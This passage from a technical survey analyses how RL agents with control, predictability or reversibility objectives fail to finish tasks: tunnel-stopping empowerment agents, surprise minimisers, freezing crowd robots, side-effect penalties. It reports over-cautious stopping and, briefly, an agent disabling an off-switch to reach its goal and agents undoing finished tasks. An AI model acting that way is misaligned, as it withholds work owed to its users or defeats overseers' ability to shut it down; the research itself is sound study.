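| 0.5 | 0.81 | −2.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.69 or more | 1 | −2.00 | 0 |

Each standard corresponds to a value of μ. A designer who asks for an average return of at least −2.2 needs a μ of 0.49. A standard of −2.7 changes nothing, because the unconstrained mix already meets it, and no mix can meet a standard of −1.9. The designer generally has to find the matching μ numerically. For the related problem of compressing data with limited distortion, *Variations on a Theme by Blahut and Arimoto* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the multiplier during each round of the algorithm, which avoids a separate search.

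Catenacci Volpi and Polani saw no obvious way to choose a fair standard for every state, so in their experiments they set a single μ for the whole world, which determined each state's standard.

### From a score to a policy

An agent that only climbed towards higher goal-directed empowerment might never reach its goal. The measure counts how many acceptable options a state offers, and the state with the most acceptable options can be far from the goal. The policy therefore puts the return back into the score. For each action, the agent averages the following over the states s′ where the action might take it:

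R + E_μ(s′) + μQ̄_μ(s′)

R is the immediate reward, E_μ(s′) is the goal-directed empowerment of the next state, and Q̄_μ(s′) is the average return of the mix that attains it. The agent takes the action with the highest score. R is not multiplied by μ, which makes no difference when R is the same for every action.

The agent does this calculation with a single look ahead. An ordinary planner would feed the new scores back into the calculation until they stopped changing. Catenacci Volpi and Polani tried a version of this. They recomputed the returns for the policy the agent would really follow, derived a new policy from them, and repeated the process, but the solution kept oscillating. So they kept the optimal returns in the formula, even though the agent might not behave optimally.

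The stopping behaviour probably explains the oscillation, though the paper doesn't offer an explanation. If the formula is calculated on the assumption that the agent will go to the goal later, a short wait seems to do little harm, so the agent stops. If the calculation is then updated to include the fact that the agent has stopped, waiting looks disastrous, so the agent sets off. Once it sets off, a short wait seems to do little harm again, and the agent stops.

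### How much control a goal leaves

In a 9 × 9 grid with an absorbing goal, Catenacci Volpi and Polani measured the two-step empowerment left at each value of μ and compared it with regret, the difference between the best possible return and the average return of the mix of sequences. At μ = 0, empowerment averaged 1.93 bits over all states and regret was 1.78. Both fell towards zero as μ increased. At μ = 128, the agent followed the optimal policy, and only four states had noticeable empowerment, at about 0.4 bits, because several sequences there were nearly as good as the best one. At μ = 0.25, the agent always reached the goal but went through states with high empowerment where it could.

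*Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, predicts the same decline in general, because optimising an objective rules out some ways of acting.

The regret figures assume that the agent tries out two actions and then takes the best route to the goal, so even the worst sequences waste only a few steps. The agent at μ = 0 instead settles where empowerment is highest and loses 1 on every step without end, yet its regret on this scale is only 1.78. The curve therefore shows how much the agent would lose by trying out its options before heading for the goal, not how well it performs.

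In a larger maze of 23 × 23 cells, with μ = 1, the goal took away the most options along the straight lines that led directly through each room. Goal-directed empowerment was low on these lines and higher on either side of them. If moves never fail, an agent whose goal is some distance away diagonally can reach any of three cells in two efficient moves, which gives it 1.58 bits of empowerment without slowing it down. An agent whose goal is straight ahead has only one efficient pair of moves, so its empowerment is zero. Empowerment along the straight lines also fell as the agent got closer to the goal.

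### The tunnel experiment

The tunnel was in a 12 × 12 grid world, with the goal at the world's edge. Going around the tunnel took much longer than going through it. The agent moved in the intended direction 80% of the time. Catenacci Volpi and Polani computed goal-directed empowerment over four steps.

- With μ at 0.03, the agent went to the entrance of the tunnel and stayed there.
- With μ at 0.04, it went one cell into the tunnel and stopped.
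- With μ at 0.17, it went through the tunnel and reached the goal, and it did so from every starting position.

Only μ, the weight on the task, changed between these runs, so it determined whether the agent finished. The minimum μ needed for the agent to finish is between 0.04 and 0.17.

These weights are very small. Inside a one-cell-wide tunnel, a slip to the side only bumps the agent into a wall, so it advances on 80% of its attempts and each cell takes 1.25 steps on average. At μ = 0.03, getting one cell closer is therefore worth about 0.04 units of information, and a modest loss of options outweighs it. (The formulas in the paper mix natural and base-2 logarithms, so the unit could be either. A bit is about 0.69 natural units.)

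### A rule for where the agent stops

Catenacci Volpi and Polani explain the stop in words and don't give a condition for it. An approximate condition follows from their policy. Suppose that moves never fail and that every action costs the same. The agent then compares E_μ + μQ̄_μ for its own cell and for each neighbouring cell. It stops at s if, for every neighbour s′,

E_μ(s) − E_μ(s′) > μ[Q̄_μ(s′) − Q̄_μ(s)]

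The agent stops where the next step would lose more information than μ times the gain in expected return. This rule is approximate in a slippery world, because the agent there compares averages over all the cells where it might land.

The small tunnel grid from the beginning can serve as a test. When moves never fail, the two parts of the score combine into

E_μ(s) + μQ̄_μ(s) = ln Σ e^(μq)

where the sum runs over the cells that the robot can be in after h steps, and q is the best return of any sequence that ends in that cell. With μ at 0 this is just the logarithm of the number of cells. For a two-step horizon, a robot that starts from C behaves as follows:

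| μ (natural units) | Where the robot comes to rest |
|---|---|
| Just above 0 to 0.19 | The cell between C and M |
| 0.19 to 0.32 | M, the mouth of the tunnel |
| 0.32 to 0.52 | Tunnel cell 3, next to the goal |
| Above 0.52 | G |

The threshold for entering the tunnel is exactly (ln 5)/5, or about 0.32. At that value, the step from M into the tunnel loses 0.67 bits of goal-directed empowerment and raises the average return by 1.45. Multiplying 1.45 by the threshold gives 0.47 natural units, or 0.67 bits, so the weighted gain in return equals the loss of empowerment.

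A designer can estimate the threshold without running the algorithm. In two steps, the agent can reach 11 cells from M but only 7 from tunnel cell 1, an empowerment loss of ln(11/7), or 0.45. If all of these cells are equally likely, the average return improves by 1.34. Dividing the loss by this improvement gives 0.34, close to the true value.

The robot that stops beside G does so for a different reason from the one that stops at M. It has already given up the room, but if it entered G it would lose the ability to do anything at all, because G is absorbing. If it could leave G again, it would not stop beside it, and would reach G whenever μ was above 0.32.

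### How much comes from looking one step ahead

When the robot evaluates staying at M, its formula calculates the return as if it will leave for the goal as soon as the horizon ends. Staying therefore looks like a short delay with a small penalty. The robot gets the same result at every step, so it never leaves. If it had to choose once between staying for ever and going to G, with no discounting and with its loss of control counted only once, the endless step penalties would outweigh the loss.

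Looking further ahead wouldn't necessarily help, however, because the result depends on how the objective counts control over time. In this same grid, with the same two-step horizon, the far-sighted robot with a control bonus on every step needs a task weight above 3.7 before it will leave the room. The one-step rule needs only 0.52 in natural units, or about 0.75 if control is measured in bits.

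The one-step rule thus explains how this agent can delay leaving indefinitely, since its formula doesn't include everything the agent loses by waiting. The rule doesn't explain every case of stopping. None of the experiments kept the world the same and changed only how far ahead the policy looked, so they can't show how much of the stopping the rule causes.

A constraint on the agent's actual reward would prevent it from postponing its goal forever. Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, studied an agent that sends messages through its actions to an observer who sees only the resulting states. They maximised the information it can send while keeping its actual long-run average reward above a chosen level. The best possible information rate falls along a concave curve as the required reward rises, so the first small reductions in reward add the most information per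 unit of reward given up. In a simulated ball-catching game, their trained agent sent 0.2 bits per step without errors while its reward fell from 1.66 to 1.5.

If the tunnel robot earned a reward of 1 each time it reached G and then restarted from C, a required average of 0.1 per step would force it to reach G at least once every ten steps on average, however much it valued its options. But Wu and colleagues' theory covers only tasks that never end, so it doesn't specify how an agent should trade control against a task it completes once.

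### Two goals and a late choice

Catenacci Volpi and Polani also tested an agent with two goals in a 13 × 13 grid. The agent had to cross a penalty cell to reach one goal, and that cell carried a penalty of 1.5 instead of the usual 1. To reach the other goal, it had to pass through cells where moves slipped 20% of the time, compared with 1% elsewhere. The agent took the slippery route when μ was 10.2, as an agent maximising only return would have done. When μ was 6.7, it took the penalised route, giving up some return to keep control over where it went.

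These weights are far larger than the 0.17 that was enough to get an agent through the tunnel. The two routes differ in return by only a fraction of a step, so μ has to be large before the difference matters. A designer therefore can't assume that a value of μ that works in one world will work in another.

Both agents delayed choosing between the goals. They moved up the middle column of the grid, from which they could still reach either goal, and turned off only when they had to. Goal-directed empowerment was high along this column because action sequences leading towards either goal met the standard. The delay did not worsen the performance of the agent with μ at 10.2, since its behaviour matched that of an optimal policy.

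Catenacci Volpi and Polani compare this with a result from control theory. Kappen (2005), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, analysed an object that random forces push about while a controller steers it towards one of several slits. While plenty of time remains, the best course is to steer between the slits, because the random forces may carry the object towards one of them without any effort from the controller. The controller should choose a slit only near the end. Delaying the choice minimises the effort needed to reach a target, and the controller's objective places no value on having options.

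An agent that chooses late, unlike one that stops short, keeps getting closer to its goals while it delays. The conflict begins at the fork, where any further progress means giving up one of the goals. Both tested agents continued past it. Under the local rule, an agent with a low enough μ would stop at the fork if turning either way lost more control than the progress was worth.

### Is stopping a form of readiness?

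Catenacci Volpi and Polani defend the agent that stops. They suggest that it behaves as if it were not fully committed to its present goal because a new one might replace it. On this view, the agent waits in a place that would serve both goals, which keeps its options open for a later task. A higher μ then looks like a stronger belief that the present goal is the real one.

A test of the idea used an 18 × 18 grid with a tunnel. One agent followed the optimal policy and went through the tunnel. The other used three-step goal-directed empowerment with μ at 0.03 and took a longer, more open route around it. After five to eight steps, the goal moved to a random place, and each agent headed for it with a new policy of the same kind as before. Over 10,000 simulations, the agent on the open route did no worse than the optimal one and perhaps slightly better.

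This is weak support for stopping. The agent in the test took a detour and kept moving, while the behaviour in dispute is waiting at an entrance. The goal also changed in every run, and the comparison counted returns only after the change, so the detour was not penalised. Even under these favourable conditions, the advantage was slight at best. If the goal had stayed where it was, the agent on the longer route would only have arrived later.

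We can use the small tunnel grid to work out how likely a change would have to be for waiting to make sense. The robot is at M, four steps from G. We assume that after each step there is a fixed chance that someone will move the goal to a random cell in the room, on average 3.2 steps from M, and that this happens at most once. If the robot is already in the tunnel when the goal moves, it has to come back out first.

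If the goal has a 10% chance of moving at each step, a robot that sets off at once takes 4.8 steps on average to reach whichever goal is in force at the time, compared with 13.2 for one that waits at M until the goal moves. Waiting is quicker only if the chance is above about 36% per step, when the robot can expect a new goal within about three steps. The threshold would be lower if the tunnel were much longer, or if the robot couldn't turn round in it.

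Goal-directed empowerment doesn't account for the chance that the goal will change. So, unlike the delivery robot between the two doors, the agent with μ at 0.03 waits in the same place whether its goal changes every few steps or never.

Being ready for a new goal also requires having the right options. In these grids a new goal could appear in any cell, so being able to reach many cells was useful preparation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if people can attain many different goals, their empowerment can't be below a certain level. But high empowerment doesn't guarantee that people can attain many goals, as their example of the irrelevant switches showed. In another example, someone rewires a set of controls so that pursuing any goal produces the outcome meant for a different one. The person using them never gets what they want, but an observer could still work out from the outcome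 which goal they were pursuing, so the outcomes carry as much information as before.

### Small worlds and later work

All of these experiments used small grids, the largest 23 × 23 cells, with five actions and horizons of at most four steps, so there were never more than 625 action sequences to consider. The agents always knew their position and exactly how likely each move was to slip. They also had the optimal returns from every cell before they started, so they knew the shortest way to the goal even when they stopped at the tunnel. Neither ignorance nor poor planning can therefore explain why they stopped. But the experiments don't show how often a learning agent, with rough estimates of both return and empowerment, would stop in the same way. Catenacci Volpi and Polani propose extending the method to continuous and partly hidden worlds with existing approximations of empowerment.

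No one appears to have published a repeat of the tunnel experiment or a direct extension of the method. Later work from the same group adds empowerment to the task reward as a weighted bonus. Rasheed's doctoral thesis, *Object Empowerment* (2026), supervised by Catenacci Volpi and Polani, measures an agent's control over particular objects, such as a tree that it can cut down with an axe. Agents with this bonus learned tasks with rare rewards faster than agents without it.

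The same conflict could arise there. The agent has 1 bit of control when it is next to the tree and holding the axe, because it can cut the tree down or leave it standing. It loses that control once it cuts the tree down, so an agent that valued only its control over the tree would never do so.

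## When steadiness, predictability or reversibility prevents completion

Some agents fail to complete their goals because their designers wanted them to be calm or careful, not because they were collecting options. People also say these agents keep things "under control", a phrase that covers several different aims. Steadiness means holding a system near a resting point, as a thermostat holds a room near 20 degrees. Predictability means keeping observations close to what the agent expects. Reversibility means avoiding steps the agent can't undo.

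Empowerment is high only when an agent could choose among many distinct outcomes, and an agent doesn't need that choice to be steady, predictable or able to reverse its actions. If the grid robot is locked in a one-cell cupboard, none of its five actions moves it. It is perfectly steady, sees the same thing at every step and can't do anything irreversible, but its empowerment is zero. A robot that wanders at random across the open floor has high empowerment and is neither steady nor predictable. In an unstable system, maximising empowerment can coincide with these other aims, as when the pendulum agents kept the pole still because they had the most control there.

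Reaching an absorbing goal G, which a robot can't leave, affects predictability, reversibility and steadiness differently. A robot resting in G is perfectly predictable, but it can't undo the step that took it there. Whether it counts as steady depends on where the designer has put the resting point.

### A pull towards two places

The simplest case needs only a position x on a line. A steadiness term pulls the system towards 0 and a task term pulls it towards a target g. If both penalties grow with the square of the distance, the cost is

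a x² + b(x − g)²

where a is the weight on steadiness and b the weight on the target. The cost is lowest where its slope, 2ax + 2b(x − g), is zero, which is at

x* = g × b/(a + b)

The system comes to rest at g times the target's share of the total weight. With g = 10 and equal weights it rests at 5. If the task counts as complete within 0.5 of the target, x* has to be at least 9.5, so the target needs 95% of the weight and a can be at most 1/19 of b. In general, for a tolerance ε,

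a/b ≤ ε/(g − ε)

A target ten times as far away, with the same tolerance, lowers the limit from 1/19 to 1/199.

Better planning doesn't help here, because the resting place has the lowest cost on every step, so even a perfect planner would go there and stay. By contrast, the robot at the tunnel stopped partly because its one-step rule ignored how long it would wait.

The result is different if the designer penalises movement instead of distance from 0. Suppose the system chooses each step, without planning ahead, to minimise a times the square of the distance moved plus b times the square of the distance still to go. Each step then closes a fraction b/(a + b) of the remaining gap. The two penalties compare as follows for g = 10 and a start at 0.

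| a/b | Resting place with a penalty on distance from 0 | Steps to get within 0.5 of the target with a penalty on movement |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.5 | 59 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 1/19 | 9.5 | 1 |

The penalty on movement delays the system's arrival at the target, while the penalty on distance makes it stop before it gets there. Both reward a kind of steadiness, but the movement penalty is zero wherever the system is at rest, so the system can come to rest at the target.

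If both penalties grow in proportion to distance instead of its square, the system goes all the way to the target when b is larger than a and stays at 0 when a is larger. Squared penalties nearly always leave a gap, because the pull towards the target fades as the system approaches it while the pull back keeps growing. Simple controllers that push in proportion to the remaining error can leave the same gap, which control engineers usually remove by adding a push that builds up for as long as the error lasts.

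### Rewards for familiar observations

In *SMiRL* (surprise minimising reinforcement learning), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents to keep the surprise of their observations low. The surprise of an observation is −log p, where p is the probability the agent's model assigns to it. The agent fits a simple statistical model to the states it has visited so far in the episode. Its reward for the next state is the logarithm of that state's probability under the model. It then adds the state to its record and refits the model. The policy also takes the model's current parameters as input, because the agent's actions affect which states will be familiar later.

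In Tetris, pieces pile up in new patterns unless the player clears them, so the board looks most familiar when it is low. After 3,000 rounds of training, the surprise-minimising agent played almost perfectly and never lost, as did an agent rewarded for not losing. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied piles and got worse. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the surprise-minimising agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge.

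All of these worlds disturb an agent that does nothing, which is why Berseth and colleagues chose them. They acknowledge that in a static world the method may find a trivial answer. They also expected it to do poorly on most Atari games, where random play already produces little variety.

The tunnel grid is static. Suppose the robot's model starts with one imaginary visit to each of the 29 cells and then counts real visits. After 20 steps at C, the model gives C a probability of 21/49 and every other cell 1/49. Another step at C produces a surprise of 0.85 in natural units, while a step to a new cell produces 3.89. G would also become familiar if the robot went there, but never more familiar than C already is.

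Waiting also makes leaving harder. After 20 steps at C, walking to G brings 75 more units of surprise over the next 100 steps than staying. After only one step at C, the difference is 28. The task penalty is 1 per step, and going to G reduces the total by 94. If surprise has a weight of 2, the robot should go if it has just arrived at C but stay if it has already waited 20 steps. A constant control bonus does not have this effect, because the bonus for waiting is the same however long the agent has waited.

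An agent that minimises surprise can also fail to reach its goal when the goal is the most predictable place in its environment. In HauntedHouse, a maze used by Berseth and colleagues, enemies chase the agent until it finds a way through randomly placed doors to a room they can't enter. The room is calm, but the agent has to go through surprising states to reach it. An agent trained only to minimise surprise didn't explore enough to find the room. With an added bonus for visiting rarely seen states, it learned to search for the doors and accept more surprise early for much less later. Similarly, an agent on a moving treadmill didn't learn a good walking gait until the researchers added a reward for novelty.

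They also added the surprise-minimising reward to ordinary task rewards, as r_task + α r_SMiRL, and found faster learning and fewer falls in a walking task. They expected such gains where the task rewards an agent for avoiding unpredictable situations such as falling or dying, as every task in this test did. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) used the same sum to manage energy demand in simulation. The best α was about 0.12, and energy use became more regular. None of these experiments tested a task where the two rewards conflict, so they don't show how large α would have to be for an agent to give up a task that leads to surprising states.

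### The dark room

Critics raised the same difficulty against the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that organisms perceive and act in ways that keep surprise low. In a passage quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith objects that the best way to reduce surprise would be to stay in a dark room and never come out. Animals don't do this, so he concludes that they must want more than to avoid surprise.

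The published reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* separates H[S], the overall uncertainty about an agent's states, from H[S|m], the uncertainty given a particular model m. Evolution and experience give an animal beliefs about the states it normally occupies, such as being fed and watered. In a dark room it would soon be hungry, which is very improbable under its model, so it has a reason to leave. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that the room might be quite normal for a bat.

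This answers the objection for animals that come with suitable beliefs, but an engineer has to put the goal in the robot's model instead of its reward. Suppose the robot's fixed model gives it a 90% chance of being in G and splits the other 10% evenly among the remaining 28 cells. Each step at C then has a surprise of 5.63 and each step at G has a surprise of 0.11, so the robot goes to G. A designer could get the same behaviour by giving the robot 5.53 more reward for each step in G than for a step anywhere else, and would have to choose the number in either case.

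SMiRL starts each episode without such beliefs and learns them from wherever the agent is, so the objection does apply to it in a static world. But Berseth and colleagues also gave the agent such beliefs in advance, by filling its record with a picture of a Tetris board they wanted, such as a checkerboard pattern. The agent then arranged the pieces to resemble it.

"Surprise minimisation" sometimes refers to a broader objective that also values having options. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* describes a sum of expected utility and the entropy of the states an agent could attain, and cites an experiment in which this sum explained people's choices better than utility alone. An agent that maximises this sum is partly keeping its options open, so it could hesitate for the same reasons as an agent that maximises empowerment. Those reasons are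 nearly the opposite of the reasons for staying in a dark room.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

A robot can stop because its route is unpredictable, even if its objective doesn't reward predictability. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this as the freezing robot problem in 2010. The robot must reach a destination without risking collisions. In a dense crowd, it finds no path that meets this requirement, so it stands still.

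*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes one cause, an "uncertainty explosion", in which cautious forecasts of where nearby people might go together cover every way forward. For example, two people walk side by side towards a robot with 1.5 metres between them, and the robot needs 1 metre to pass. If the forecast widens the space each person might occupy by 20 centimetres on each side for every second ahead, the predicted gap shrinks by 40 centimetres per second. After 1.25 seconds the predicted gap is too narrow, so a robot due to meet them in three seconds calculates that it can't get through, even if both people keep walking straight.

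More accurate forecasts help in that example, but the same paper notes an argument that even perfect ones would not be enough. Suppose the two people are walking 80 centimetres apart. A perfect forecast of where they would go if the robot weren't there would show no room for it to pass. But they would probably step aside for the robot, as people do for each other. Unless the robot models this cooperation, it will treat an open route as closed.

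That makes freezing a case of stopping short, if the crowd really would make way. Caution can also make a robot late. *L2B* (2020) observes that above a certain congestion level, the planner classifies all forward paths as unsafe, and the robot either freezes or takes an unnecessary detour. This is a more extreme version of how the goal-directed agent avoided slippery cells. *L2B*'s remedy is to let the robot ask pedestrians for space.

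In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) instead have the robot predict where people are heading, work out the zone in which it would be likely to freeze or get in the way, and steer around it. They report over 80% less freezing than with earlier methods in difficult scenes, and success rates up to 50% higher. Neither remedy changes the robot's goal.

### Penalties for lost possibilities

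Some tasks require irreversible actions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an omelette, which can't be made without breaking eggs. An agent forbidden to make its starting state unreachable won't make the omelette, however large the reward. The same rule would usefully stop the agent from breaking a vase it could walk around.

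They therefore prefer a penalty to a rule. At each step the agent receives

r − β d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, β the weight on caution, and d a measure of how far the present state s has departed from a baseline state s′. The unreachability measure is 1 minus the agent's ability to get back to the baseline. Relative reachability is the average loss, over all states, in the agent's ability to reach them. The first measure has the same value whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. The second grows with the damage.

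When the grid robot steps into G, it goes from being able to reach all 29 cells to being able to reach one. If time doesn't count in measuring reachability, the relative penalty is 28/29, or 0.97. Whether the robot pays it once or for ever depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

- The starting state is the baseline throughout.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never done anything.
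- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Suppose the only reward is 100 for reaching G, γ is 0.99, and the run continues after the robot enters. With the stepwise baseline, the robot receives a penalty of 0.97β once, so it enters if β is below about 104. With the starting-state baseline, it receives that penalty on every later step, for a discounted total of 97β, so it enters only if β is below about 1.04. The inaction baseline gives the same limit as the starting-state baseline, because nothing in the grid changes by itself.

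A poor baseline can make an agent undo a finished task. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small test worlds, a conveyor belt carried a vase towards its end, where it would fall and break, and the agent earned a reward for taking the vase off. Under the inaction baseline, in which the vase breaks, several versions of the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because they would have kept being penalised if it had stayed intact. The stepwise baseline removed this behaviour.

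### When the penalty cancels the goal

Attainable utility preservation extends the idea from reaching states to earning rewards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave an agent a set of extra reward functions, often random ones, that it doesn't pursue. For each, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the best return it could get after taking action a in state s. Its reward becomes

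R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where ∅ means doing nothing and λ is the weight on caution. The fraction measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to earn the extra rewards. Because the formula uses the absolute change, gains in ability cost as much as losses. An empowerment bonus would reward the gains.

Reaching the goal ends the episode in most of their test worlds, and after that the agent can't earn any of the extra rewards. Every Qᵢ(s, a) is then zero, so the fraction is exactly 1. The goal was worth 1, which leaves

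1 − λ

for reaching it. Doing nothing costs nothing, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. Turner and colleagues observed this in their experiments, whichever random rewards they drew. At their usual setting of 0.67, finishing is still worth 0.33, less whatever the agent pays for moving there. A low discount factor raised the cost of moving, because the estimates then depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings.

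With suitable settings, the agent in these worlds reached its goal without wedging a crate into a corner or bumping into a person, even when the method used only five random rewards.

In one test, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling an off-switch that was about to end the episode. The designers wanted it to leave the switch alone and not finish. A version that planned nine steps ahead left the switch alone when the penalty's weight, λ, was 0.67. A version that learned from experience, and compared only single steps, left it alone only when λ was above 1. A penalty that strong also kept this second version from reaching its goals in other tests.

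Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent becomes effective, which avoids starting with too little caution. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight while the system runs, using a statistical method that limits the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This limit doesn't ensure that the agent completes its tasks, since an agent that did nothing could often meet it too.

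### Keeping future tasks possible

A weak penalty may let the agent finish its task but no longer protect anything. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) compared a reward for being able to return to the starting state with a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. They gave each reward the highest weight at which the agent still completed its current task.

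In one world the agent had to push a box out of its way. Pushing it sideways left it movable and pushing it down wedged it in a corner, but either push made the starting state unreachable. The agent rewarded for reversibility therefore lost as much either way, so it took the shorter route and wedged the box. In two puzzles where it had to collect coins, which disappear permanently, it caused two and three side effects per episode, the same as an agent with no such reward. The agent rewarded for future tasks avoided the side effects in the box world and the first puzzle. In the second puzzle, which needed a neural network approximation, it averaged about one.

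The future-task reward also removes some of the incentive to wait beside a goal for ever. At each ordinary step the agent receives (1 − γ)βV, where V is its average prospect on a future task. In a state that ends the present task it receives the full βV, which is also the total it would get by staying in that state for ever. Raising the discount factor therefore no longer increases the value of waiting. But the agent still loses some reward by finishing if the final state offers worse prospects for future tasks, as G does in the tunnel grid.

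A reward for keeping future tasks possible creates a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. In their simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer who will eat it, after which no future task can involve that dish. Once trained, the agent with this reward took a longer path to its goal in every episode in order to remove the dish from the belt. When the reward excluded future tasks that would have become impossible even if the agent had done nothing, the agent went straight to its goal.

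"Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability" argues that an agent maximising empowerment would avoid irreversible side effects but would also interfere with other people's irreversible actions. Penalising only a loss of empowerment would miss some side effects, because empowerment measures how many outcomes are available, not which ones. If the agent destroyed a vase but gained access to a plate of sushi, its empowerment could stay the same, and it would then receive no penalty for destroying the vase.

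### Agents that estimate what they can undo

These penalties depend on knowing which states remain reachable. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) estimate this with less computation. They define an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to the state in which the agent took it. To approximate this, they train a neural network to predict which of two shuffled observations from the same run came first. If the network predicts the order with confidence, the change between them was probably irreversible. For example, a broken vase always comes after a whole one, but a robot may be on the left of a room before or after it is on the right.

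Grinsztajn and colleagues used their estimate of reversibility in two ways. Reversibility-aware exploration subtracts a penalty from the reward when an action seems hard to undo, so the agent may still take the action if the reward is large enough. Reversibility-aware control rejects any action whose estimate falls below a threshold and draws another. They recommend the penalty for exploration and the ban for settings where safety comes first.

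The difference between banning irreversible actions and penalising them matters in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them. Many irreversible pushes ruin a level, and a penalty helps an agent avoid them. But solving a level can require an irreversible push, such as moving a box onto a marked square against a wall or in a corner. A perfectly enforced ban would make such a level unsolvable, while a penalty leaves it solvable if the reward outweighs the penalty. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* reports that penalising irreversible actions improved performance on Sokoban.

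Errors in the reversibility estimate can also affect completion. Grinsztajn and colleagues warn that if an agent always visits one state before another, the network will treat that order as fixed, even if the agent could go back. A robot that had learned to always walk straight from C to M could therefore classify its own route as irreversible, and a ban on irreversible actions would then keep it in the room. To avoid this, they rely on the agent's policy changing during training and staying partly random.

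Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, estimate reversibility by counting how often the agent returns to a state within a set number of steps. They combine a penalty for hard-to-reverse actions with a rollback, which puts the agent back in its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected. They tested the combination over 100,000 episodes in each of two standard grid worlds.

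| | Ordinary learner | With penalty and rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff world: falls per episode | 2.21 | 0.004 |
| Cliff world: average return | −400 | −180 |
| Taxi world: illegal pick-ups and drop-offs per episode | 110 | 0.07 |
| Taxi world: average return | −1,653 | −567 |
| Taxi world: share of passengers delivered | 99.4% | 98.5% |

In the last row, the share of undelivered passengers rose slightly, from 0.6% to 1.5%, although the average return improved greatly. Sorstkins and colleagues attribute the extra failures to a more cautious policy. They also warn that rolling back too readily can suppress learning altogether.

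Rollback alone did slightly better than the full method in both worlds, and the penalty alone did slightly worse than ordinary learning. The results support undoing mistakes more than avoiding irreversible actions. But rollback means restoring an earlier state, which is possible in a simulator but not for a robot that has dropped a vase.

### Conditions for failure

Steadiness prevents completion when the combined objective makes the agent settle farther from the target than the tolerance allows. Predictability prevents it when the route or the goal is less predictable than somewhere the agent could stay, and the extra surprise, multiplied by its weight, exceeds the task's reward. A collision rule also prevents completion if the agent can't predict the route well enough to judge it safe. Reversibility prevents completion when every route includes an irreversible step that a rule forbids or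 whose weighted penalty exceeds the reward.

Because these conditions differ, a change to the world can remove one obstacle and leave the others. In the table, a far-sighted robot starts at C with one aim so strong that the task affects its choice only between options that satisfy that aim equally well. The reversibility aim penalises only irreversible steps.

| World | Steadiness, with C as the resting point | Predictability | Reversibility |
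|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel grid, G absorbing | Stays at C | Stays at C | Never enters G |
| The robot can leave G again | Stays at C | Stays at C | Reaches G |
| Random jolts in the room, none in the tunnel or G | Keeps returning to C | Reaches G | Never enters G |

Making G the resting point would bring the steady robot to its goal in all three worlds. The reversible robot would still not enter G in the first and third worlds, because moving the resting point does not make the last step reversible.

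## Ways to combine control with a goal

Designers include control in the objective, even though leaving it out would remove the conflict with the goal, because many tasks reward an agent too rarely for it to learn them. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player earns a reward only for finding an object or reaching the exit of a room. An agent that tries actions at random hardly ever does either. The designer could reward the agent for getting closer to the exit, but that requires computing the shortest route, which amounts to solving the task.

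A control bonus gives the agent feedback at every step, and the designer doesn't need to know the route to the goal. The difficulty is keeping these benefits without making the robot wait at the mouth of a tunnel it needs to go through because it would have less control inside.

### A weighted sum

The most direct design adds the two together. Leibfried and colleagues define the value of a state s by

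V(s) = max average of [αR(s, a) + β log(q(a | s, s′)/π(a | s)) + γV(s′)]

where α is the task weight, β is the weight on control, and the average is over the agent's action a and the next state s′. The policy gives action a the probability π(a | s). An observer who has seen the agent move from s to s′ gives it the probability q(a | s, s′). If the move makes the action much easier to guess, the action had a distinctive effect and the logarithm is large. The maximum is over both π and q. With β at 0 and α at 1, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, the standard rule that a state is worth the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. With α at 0, only control counts.

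The best q and the best policy depend on each other, so solving the equation takes two loops. The inner loop improves q and the policy in turn, as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm does, and the outer loop updates the values. Leibfried and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution and that each outer round multiplies the largest possible error by γ or less. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and known transition probabilities. In the nine-action grid described earlier, with both weights at 1, the values start at most 84 away from the solution and are within 0.01 of it after 177 rounds.

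The method has two variants. In the first, the agent learns control and the task together, so the bonus depends on how informative its own actions are. In the second, a separate policy learns control without any task, and the agent then receives that policy's information in each state as a fixed bonus. This leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with an extra reward. The agent never finishes if the bonuses it would lose by finishing outweigh the reward for reaching the goal.

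A calculation that converges finds the best policy for the combined objective, even if that policy is to wait beside G for ever.

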